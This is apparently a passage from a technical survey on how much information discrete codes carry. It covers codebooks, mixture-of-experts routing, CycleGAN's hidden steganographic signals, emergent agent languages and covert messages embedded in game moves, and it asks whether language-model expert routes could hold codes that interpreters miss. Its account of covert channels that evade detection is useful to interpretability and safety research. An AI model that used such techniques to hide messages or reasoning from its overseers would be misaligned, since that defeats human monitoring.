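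The example also contains a bit that neither code reveals alone, namely whether a point's first coordinate is between 2 and 6. Suppose the points are spread evenly over the square. The first code shows whether a point is in the left or right half, but half the points in each half are in that range. The second code shows whether the point is to the left or right of the first code's choice, and again half the points in either case are in the range. The two codes together give the answer, because a point is in the range if it is in the left half and to the right of the first choice, or in the right half and to the left of it. This is the exclusive-or from the earlier parity example, but here it comes from ordinary compression, with no reward for concealment. Real data are rarely spread so evenly, so a single code would usually give some clue.

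Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Image Generation using Residual Quantization*, applied the method to images of 256 × 256 pixels. They encoded each image as an 8 × 8 grid with four codes at each position, all from one codebook of 16,384 entries, for a total of 3,584 bits per image. They also rebuilt images from only the first one, two or three codes at each position. The last column gives the FID, which measures how far the rebuilt images as a group differ from real ones (lower is better).

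| Codes added up at each position | Reconstruction error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 100.86 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 22.74 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 7.66 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 4.73 |

The FID improves much more than the reconstruction error, so the later codes mostly supply fine detail that makes an image look real. The first row probably underestimates how much the first code captures, because Lee and colleagues trained the decoder only on sums of all four codes.

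K entries and D stages can produce up to K^D different sums. A single codebook would need 2⁵⁶ entries to match four codes from 16,384 entries. Sharing one codebook between the stages complicates labelling, because the same entry can be a first guess in one place and a correction in another.

### How far a router resembles a codebook

Zhong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *RQ-MoE*, describe residual quantization as a degenerate mixture of experts, in which the nearest-entry search does the routing and the chosen entry is the only expert that runs. *Latent Prototype Routing* (2025) starts from the router and treats its rows as the centres of clusters of tokens. The algebra supports the comparison. For a token's vector x and the router's row rᵢ for expert i,

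‖x − rᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 rᵢ · x + ‖rᵢ‖².

The first term is the same for every expert. If all the rows have the same length, the last term is too, so the expert with the highest score rᵢ · x is the one whose row is nearest to x. Top-k selection then finds the k nearest rows. If the lengths differ, a longer row can score higher than a row that is nearer to the token.

Training also updates the rows somewhat as it does codebook entries. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that each token an expert processes changes that expert's row by a multiple of the token's vector. The row therefore becomes a weighted sum of those vectors, much as a codebook entry becomes the average of the vectors assigned to it. When they replaced the learned rows in a 1-billion-parameter model with running averages of this kind, perplexity rose only modestly, and the load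 was more even than with either of the usual balancing methods. This is good evidence that much of what a router learns is a codebook of its tokens, at least at that scale.

The likeness is weaker in models trained with a penalty on uneven expert use. The penalty changes every row on every token, whichever experts ran, so all the rows drift in a shared direction. In the three layers that Ahrac and colleagues examined, the average cosine similarity between rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias method.

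A residual quantizer learns to reconstruct its input, so its second stage gains nothing by repeating the first. Successive layers are a little like these stages, because each router works on a vector that the previous layer has changed. But a router learns only from the model's final loss, as *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts* (2025) points out. Nothing rewards layer 6 for choosing experts that add to what layer 5's choice revealed, and the first seven layers of gpt-oss-20b repeat each other a good deal. Attention also brings in new information between choices, so the layers have no fixed vector to describe in finer detail.

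The difference in training also affects single choices. If two distant vectors share a codebook entry, they are reconstructed less accurately, so training tends to separate them. A router isn't trained to reconstruct vectors, so it lacks this pressure to separate them. This fits the finding by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick that distant vectors can get similar scores.

The decoder in VQ-VAE also receives only the chosen entries, whereas an expert receives the token's full vector. *On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2024) combines the two designs by selecting experts with a codebook instead of a trained router, but it keeps a continuous path alongside the codes to prevent information loss. The 9,216-bit grid therefore shows what discrete choices can carry when they are the only path and training rewards every useful bit. Neither condition holds for an ordinary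 router.

### Entries that go unused

A codebook often carries far less information than its size allows, because many entries are never used. Training moves an entry only towards the vectors assigned to it, so an entry that starts too far from the data to be assigned any stays where it is. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes this problem, called codebook collapse, as longstanding and notes that it can be especially pronounced in large codebooks.

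*Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) reports that in a system that lets vehicles share what their sensors detect, only four of the 1,024 codebook entries still received significant updates by the eleventh pass through the training data. If only those four are in use, each code carries at most 2 bits instead of 10.

Counting the entries in use can also be misleading. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) compares two codebooks in which every entry gets some use. The effective number of entries is 10.00 in the codebook whose entries are used evenly, but 1.02 in the one where a single entry dominates. A choice among that many equally likely options carries 3.3 bits in the first case and 0.03 bits in the second.

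Developers have several ways to keep codebook entries in use, much as load balancing keeps experts in use. SoundStream, an audio compressor described in *Beyond Stationarity* (2026), replaces rarely used entries with random vectors from the current batch. SimVQ passes the whole codebook through one learned transformation, so training on the chosen entry also moves the others. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026), resetting idle entries to an average of recent encoder outputs improved the reconstructions of both designs tested. So the idle capacity was useful, at least where the decoder received information only through the codes.

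### A language model that runs on codes

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added codebooks to trained language models to make the models easier to interpret. They replaced the output of each attention head, or of each feed-forward block, with the sum of the k codebook entries most similar to it in direction. Each codebook had 10,000 entries by default. They then continued training so that the models could adapt.

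| Model | Entries summed | Loss | Next token right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, ordinary | – | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Codes at the attention heads | 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Codes at the attention heads | 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Codes at the feed-forward blocks | 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 160 million parameters, ordinary | – | 2.72 | 46.8% |

With eight codes per head, the larger model predicts about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. Tamkin and colleagues call the degradation modest, which is fair given how little information each head can now pass on, but it would be too large for a commercial model.

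The paper computes the capacity of a codebook with the same formula as the counting limit for experts. Choosing eight codes from 10,000 gives log₂ C(10,000, 8) ≈ 91 bits. That is a tight limit for one head, but the model has 24 layers of 16 heads, each with its own codebook. Together, the 384 codebooks can carry about 35,000 bits per token, more than twice the 16,384 bits in the model's whole hidden vector (1,024 numbers of 16 bits each). In the version the paper analyses, information can pass from one token to another only through the codes, but they are not a full record of the model's state because the feed-forward blocks keep their continuous outputs.

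Many codes were easy to describe. One responded to months after a preposition, and another to names starting with B. Tamkin and colleagues wrote text patterns for a set of such features and compared each code with the best single neuron in the network. The codes' precision was more than 30% higher on average. They acknowledge that they picked codes that looked simple, so the comparison doesn't show how readable a typical code is. In the larger models, many codes had no comprehensible meaning.

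Setting the codes by hand changed what the model wrote. Normally 7.5% of its texts mentioned football. Swapping in 18 football codes across eight heads raised this to 47.5%, and filling every place in those heads with a football code raised it to 95%. So the codes for a topic repeat the same information, unlike those in a parity code.

A small model trained on an artificial task gave a similar result. The task has 100 states, each written as two digits, and the model must predict the next state. Codes identified the states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Replacing a state's codes in all the relevant feed-forward layers made the model predict almost as if it were in another state, but replacing them in only one layer had a much smaller effect.

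These tests could not have found meaning that exists only in combinations of codes, because Tamkin and colleagues started each one with codes that were interpretable on their own. They do note that combinations could carry meaning. For example, codes 1 and 2 together might stand for happiness, and codes 1 and 3 for cars. They think the model is unlikely to do this extensively, because it picks codes by a simple similarity rule that makes complex selections difficult.

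That argument is weaker than it looks because the rule is simple but the layers that produce the vector are not. If two entries point in clearly different directions from the rest, a vector equal to their sum will normally select exactly those two, so the earlier layers can choose the pair by producing that vector. The two-stage example above needed only a nearest-entry search to create a bit that neither code reveals. Tamkin and colleagues suggest looking for codes that regularly fire together. This would find the happiness pair but miss a parity code, because its parts are independent.

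In their smaller model, each codebook has 10,000 entries, but only 11 to 3,071 of them, depending on the codebook, were ever active on the test data. A choice among 11 entries carries at most 3.5 bits, compared with 13.3 for a choice among all 10,000. But starting with a smaller codebook made the model less accurate, so the extra entries seem to help during training even if most of them end up unused.

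### Single codes and complete signatures

Later work has mostly continued to interpret codes one at a time. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) learns a codebook for the hidden states of a frozen language model and treats each entry as one concept, described by the tokens assigned to it, which is also how people label experts. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) tests how much an entry reveals about a text's label, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. On average, 60% to 76% of an entry's tokens came from texts with the same label, compared with 50% by chance for two labels and 25% for four. If an entry's tokens split 76 to 24 between two equally common labels, knowing the entry still leaves about 0.8 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the label.

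Some entries tracked sentiment much more closely. The word "entertainment" selected entry 137 in a negative review, where 91% of the entry's tokens came from negative reviews, and entry 73 in a positive one, where 97% came from positive reviews. A description based only on the word would leave out this difference in sentiment.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and reads codes as a sequence. The model reasons in codes instead of words, and a separate decoder is trained to turn the sequence back into readable text. A person who had only a description of each code might not be able to follow the sequence.

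*Lngram v2* (2026) offers the closest comparison between the two ways of reading. It describes a memory that a model addresses with discrete codes computed from its hidden state. The researchers discarded the hidden state and searched for similar cases using only the codes. The complete set of codes recovered a substantial part of the meaning that the same kind of search finds in the hidden state, and single codes also had stable links to particular concepts. These results don't show whether the complete set holds information that the separate codes lack, since many weak clues could add up to the same result. One test would be to predict each concept by adding up the codes' separate associations, then check whether the full pattern predicts it better.

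## Codes that networks and agents learn when they must pass information on

A VQ-VAE's codes store a lot of detail because its designers give the decoder no other input. Training can also lead a network to store information in spare capacity that nobody meant it to use. An early example is CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style into another. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and found that it stored details of the photographs in the maps, in patterns too faint to see.

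### Photographs stored in maps

CycleGAN trains two networks side by side. One of them, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and the other, G, turns a map y into a photograph. The training data contain no matched pairs. Instead, separate networks called discriminators check whether the results look real, and a cycle-consistency loss measures how much a round trip changes an image:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖.

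A street map omits most of what a photograph shows, such as the colour of the roofs, so many photographs fit the same map. If F produced only an ordinary map, G would lack the information to restore the original photograph, and the loss would stay high. F can lower the loss by adding information about the photograph to the map, as long as the discriminator still classifies the map as real.

Chu and colleagues used about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One test photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as plain grey, yet G put the dots back in the right places. Something similar happened with nearly every photograph they tried.

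Raising the local contrast of the maps brought out fine patterns in areas that had looked empty. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the maps changed the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect, while JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine-grained variation rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

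A map has plenty of room for such variation. Suppose it has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, and F can record one bit in each value by raising it one level or leaving it alone. That gives 196,608 bits, or about 25 kilobytes, which is enough for a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

Chu and colleagues also tested how the code represents an object by painting a tree onto a grass field in two different places. They made a map from each edited photograph and subtracted the original map from it. When they added both differences to the original map, G drew both trees. But the difference for one tree extended far beyond the tree's position. Adding it to the map of another photograph did not always produce a tree, so the pattern can't be reliably labelled "tree" across maps.

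Training also made G more sensitive to faint patterns while F was learning to write them into the maps. Chu and colleagues could alter almost any map so that it looked the same but made G produce a photograph of their choice, and the changes this required became smaller as training went on.

### Attempts to remove the hidden signal

Noise disrupts the signal, so one defence is to add noise during training. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) tested this and a second defence, an extra training term called a guess loss. Both made CycleGAN more robust and improved its translations, but a model trained with the guess loss could still hide a little information, such as road markings in street scenes.

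The same paper found hidden signals in all three cycle-consistent methods it examined, even on data where each image had exactly one counterpart in the other style. This complicates the explanation from Chu and colleagues, who attributed the hiding to the difference in complexity between photographs and maps, because here a correct translation would have been enough to restore the input. A faint copy of the input may be easier to learn than a correct translation.

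Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, saw the effect in StarGAN, a program that edits faces. Adding glasses to a face removed its wrinkles and moles, and taking the glasses off brought almost all of them back. To isolate the hidden information, they ran a face editor with no change requested, so the output should have matched the input. The output lacked fine detail in the hair and wrinkles, but a second pass restored it.

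Blurring, flipping and rotating the edited images during training did not break the code, and the program still met the cycle requirement without showing the details. The paper's solution gives the last layers of the network the fine detail directly, so that the network has less need to hide anything, and adds a discriminator that checks for such detail. The residual stream of a mixture-of-experts language model already provides a direct path of this kind.

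*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) compared three remedies on microscope images of cell nuclei. Its CycleGAN turned drawn outlines into realistic images and back. In one severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, yet the network restored the whole drawing almost perfectly. The discriminator had little basis for rejecting the image, because an image with missing nuclei still looks like a microscope image.

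The researchers applied each remedy to the images before the return trip. They then used the generated images and restored outlines to train a program that finds nuclei, and tested it on real images. The F1 scores below are averages over three runs. The loose test requires a predicted nucleus and a real one to overlap by 50%, and the strict test requires 75%.

| Remedy | Hidden signal, judged by eye | F1, loose test | F1, strict test |
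|---|---|---|---|
| None | Present | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Denoising network | Reduced | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Random noise | Removed | 50.3% | 44.5% |
| Filter that removes the finest detail | Removed | 74.0% | 67.4% |

Random noise removed the signal but made training unstable, and its scores on the loose test had a standard deviation of 37 points. The filter worked well because it deleted the half of the frequency range that held the code. A network could move its code to the remaining half, though Utz and colleagues saw no sign of this. On a second, less varied set of images, the ordinary CycleGAN hid less to begin with.

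### Symbols that work on random noise

A map contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, but other researchers have studied codes in a much narrower channel, where one network sends another a single symbol. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) used a game in which two agents, both neural networks, look at the same two pictures. The pictures show different concepts from a list of 463, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which picture is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver then picks a picture, and both agents earn a point if it is the target.

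To encourage the agents to use symbols that name the concepts, a second version of the game gives them different pictures of the same concepts, so the receiver might see a different beaver. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained agents on each version, then tested them on both versions and on pairs of random-noise vectors, where guessing is right 50% of the time.

| Training | Same pictures | Different pictures | Random noise |
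|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents communicated very well about noise, which contains no concepts, but their symbols could still have had conceptual meaning. Suppose a symbol meant "the picture that looks more like a dog". Two random vectors would almost always differ slightly on that measure, so the agents could use this symbol to succeed on noise.

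Comparing the agents' internal vectors therefore gives stronger evidence. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar the sender's vectors were for each pair of pictures, did the same for the receiver, and correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation was 0.98 when both agents saw the same pictures. The correlation with the agents' input vectors, which came from a network trained to recognise objects, was only 0.33. The agents' vectors had thus become aligned with each other without closely reflecting what the pictures showed. For example, two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

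The symbols also encoded comparisons between the target and the other picture. When the researchers swapped which of two noise vectors was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. Suppose someone labeled symbol 17 the way people label experts, by collecting all the targets for which the sender used it and describing what they had in common. The description would leave out the other picture, which also affected the sender's choice.

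*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) cautions that agents in this kind of research usually receive their pictures through a fixed, pretrained network, as they did here. The results therefore concern how symbols relate to that network's output, not how the agents would learn to see for themselves.

Distinguishing two pictures takes only one bit, so the game might be too easy to require concepts. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) studies a harder version in which the receiver must find the target among 128 images. It points out that agents could still win with something like a hash, a short code computed from low-level content, perhaps even from the pixels. The harder game requires more bits, but they need not stand for anything a person would recognise. With a 14-bit hash, two unrelated images would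 share the same code once in 16,384 cases, so the target would be the only match in more than 99% of rounds.

### Codes with little to spare

The symbols that agents learn to send might contain far more information than the game requires. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, using a game in which they could calculate the minimum information needed exactly. The sender sees an 8-bit number and sends one of 1,024 symbols. The receiver already knows k of the bits and must give the whole number.

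Let m be the message. It depends only on the number, so its entropy is at most 8 bits. The receiver has to work out the 8 − k missing bits from the message, so

8 ≥ H(m) ≥ 8 − k.

If the receiver already knows five of the eight bits, the sender can succeed by sending either the other three or all eight. The reward does not favour the shorter message.

The messages nevertheless stayed close to the minimum in every version where the receiver lacked at least one bit, and with all three training methods the researchers tried. The same happened in a game where the agents had to sort pictures of two-digit numbers into between 2 and 100 classes. This takes 1 to 6.6 bits, and the vocabulary allowed up to 10.

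One training method replaces the discrete symbol with a continuous blend of symbols. A temperature setting controls how close the blend is to a single symbol. Training with messages closer to single symbols led to lower entropy. Kharitonov and colleagues suggest that codes with more information are harder for two networks to coordinate on. In a further test, they shuffled all the training labels, so the agents could succeed only by memorising pictures. Networks joined by a continuous link memorised almost everything within 150 passes through the data. With a nearly discrete channel, accuracy on the training pictures was still well below 20% after 200 passes.

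This tendency towards short messages helps explain the result on noise. Kharitonov and colleagues point out that naming one of about 500 categories takes 9 bits, while comparing something like average brightness takes only a few. The tendency can therefore move a code away from human concepts. It limits how much information a code can carry beyond what the task needs, but doesn't make the code easier to read.

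The sender's code was no longer economical in one version of the number game, where the receiver knew all eight bits and needed no message. The sender's symbols still contained considerable information about the number. Shuffling the messages barely changed the receiver's accuracy, so it was ignoring them. This version is the closest to an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, whose later layers can read the information they use from the residual stream.

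Routers differ from these senders because load balancing pushes them to use all their experts about equally. The entropy stayed near the minimum even though two of the three training methods rewarded the sender for choosing its symbols more randomly. But that reward was for randomness in each choice, not for using the vocabulary evenly over all inputs.

Kharitonov and colleagues analysed only runs in which the agents succeeded, and the fit to the minimum became looser when messages could contain several symbols. In a broader check, *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) trained agents under hundreds of settings in a game where the receiver picks the sender's object from a larger group. In a search with 411 randomly chosen settings, more successful agents tended to have higher-entropy codes (a correlation of 0.57), but many codes had more entropy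 than their success required. They therefore decline to call this strict minimisation, though they say their brief analysis can't settle the matter. They measured the entropy of single symbols rather than whole messages, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

Even these looser codes left most of the channel unused. In the languages that most resembled human ones, the agents used about 1,000 different words, out of up to about 10,000 available. In the best run, each message had 16 words from a vocabulary of 9,721, so it could hold about 212 bits. Each object had 11 attributes with six possible values each, or 28.4 bits in total, so a sender that always described the same object the same way could use at most about an eighth of that capacity.

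### Messages in the moves of a game

An agent with no message channel can still send a message through its actions if it has several good actions to choose from. In *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021) studied a setting in which a sender receives a message and then plays an unrelated game. A receiver watches the moves and guesses the message. Both earn the game's score, plus a bonus if the guess is right.

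A player that always makes the same move in the same situation reveals nothing by making it. If M is the message and A the next move, then, given everything that has happened so far,

I(M;A) = H(A) − H(A|M) ≤ H(A).

The message affects the next state of the game only through the move, so seeing the states gives no information about the message beyond what the moves give. The whole game can therefore carry at most the sum of these entropies over all moves, and this limit is higher when play is more random.

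The method that Sokota and colleagues propose first trains a player to act as randomly as it can while still scoring well. The player then sends a message by using it in place of some of the randomness in each move. Suppose the sender would normally go left 75% of the time and right 25%, and the message is one fair bit. The sender goes left if the bit is 0 and tosses a fair coin to choose a direction if it is 1. It still goes left 75% of the time on average, so its expected score is unchanged. The move has 0.81 bits of entropy, of which the coin toss contributes 0.5 on average, so the move gives the receiver 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits of information about the message. The receiver knows that the bit is 1 if the sender goes right, but only that 0 is twice as likely as 1 if the sender goes left. The next move can reduce the remaining uncertainty.

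On a 4 × 4 grid, the sender had to get from one corner to the opposite corner within eight moves. It always or nearly always reached the goal, and it sent one of 128 messages with almost no errors. Only 20 routes take the minimum of six moves, so the code also had to use detours.

The larger tests used two standard control problems. In Cartpole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, the message was a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 bits. In the video game Pong, the message was an image of 22 × 22 pixels, or 484 bits. At suitable settings, the receiver recovered every pixel while the sender got the best possible score.

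The message did not lower the score in these games because many of the moves hardly matter, like the choice between interchangeable routes. In general, the method guarantees the same average score as the random player, not the score of the best possible player, so a game where random play scores badly leaves less room for a message.

Sokota and colleagues also replaced some moves with random ones. In Cartpole, the image got worse but the score stayed perfect. In Pong, the image survived and the score fell, though the sender still won about 80% of its games with 5% random moves. With 50% random moves, both the play and the image were poor.

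An observer who expected this random style of play would see moves at their normal frequencies, so the message could meet Cachin's definition of perfect security. But the researchers designed this code; no agent discovered it in training. The receiver also needs a copy of the sender's playing policy to decode the message.

### What the training rewarded

CycleGAN's loss falls with every detail of the photograph that G restores from the map, so training always favours putting more information in the map. The discriminator penalises changes that look unreal, which pushes the extra information into forms that are hard to see, even without a direct reward for concealment.

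A shared reward puts weaker pressure on agents to pass on information, because sending more earns them nothing extra once they can do the task. In the number game, when the receiver lacked three bits, the messages carried about three bits. Agents trained with a shared reward can also fail to develop any code. About 20% of runs succeeded in the number game with one common training method, and 19 of 100 succeeded in the game with different pictures.

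Sokota and colleagues use an example to show why codes may never get started. A sender has one of two equally likely messages to pass on and can make moves worth 4, 3 or 0 points. The pair gets a bonus of ζ if the receiver identifies the message. If the sender always takes the 4 points, the receiver has to guess, and they earn 4 + ζ/2 on average. If the sender takes 4 points for one message and 3 for the other, they average 3.5 + ζ, which is more whenever ζ is above 1. But a sender that has settled on the best move gains nothing by starting to signal if the receiver ignores its moves, and the receiver has no reason to pay attention to moves that reveal nothing.

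On the grid, Sokota and colleagues also used reward to train an agent to develop its own code, with a receiver that always made the best possible guess. The agent did well when there were 8 or 32 possible messages. With 128, the receiver identified the message only slightly more than half the time, although the designed code showed that the grid had enough room for that many.

CycleGAN largely avoids this problem because training adjusts both networks together, and a small improvement in either one can lower the loss immediately. The layers of a language model also learn together, so the difficulty of getting started is only a weak reason to expect no code in its routes. A better reason is that later layers rarely need such a code, since they can usually get the same information elsewhere. The abnormal fall in loss suggests that expert choice with small pools was an exception.

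### Working out a code from outside

An outsider who wants to read a learned code usually can't see everything the sender sees. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, try to recover the meaning of messages from what the receiver does next. In their game, a speaker sees a goal on a grid and sends a message to a listener, who walks to the goal. The outsider sees the message and the listener's steps, but not the goal or the starting square.

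The listener's steps narrow down where the goal can be, if the listener doesn't waste any. On a 4 × 4 grid, a listener who goes right twice and up once must have started in the two left columns and the bottom three rows. The goal must then be in the two right columns and the top three rows, which leaves 6 of the 16 squares. If the listener takes different steps after the same message on another occasion, those steps rule out more squares.

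Cope and McBurney trained a network to do this on a 5 × 5 grid. The network proposes a starting square and a goal, simulates how a good player would move, and adjusts its proposals until the simulated moves match the observed ones. It never saw the goals that the messages referred to, but it identified 12 of the 25 exactly. It placed another 12 one step away and the last within two steps.

The test conditions favoured the decoder because the researchers assigned the messages themselves instead of letting agents develop a code, and because the simulated player used the same policy that had produced the observed moves. The researchers call the results preliminary.

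Applying the idea to expert choices would be harder because it requires a reader whose behaviour depends on the code. If the later layers ignore the routes, as the receiver with all eight bits ignored its messages, an outsider cannot learn the code from their behaviour. The decoder for gpt-oss-20b avoided this problem because it was trained on texts paired with their traces. Cope and McBurney's method also assumes that each message has one fixed meaning, so applying it to one expert choice at a time would not break a parity code, however many examples the outsider collected.
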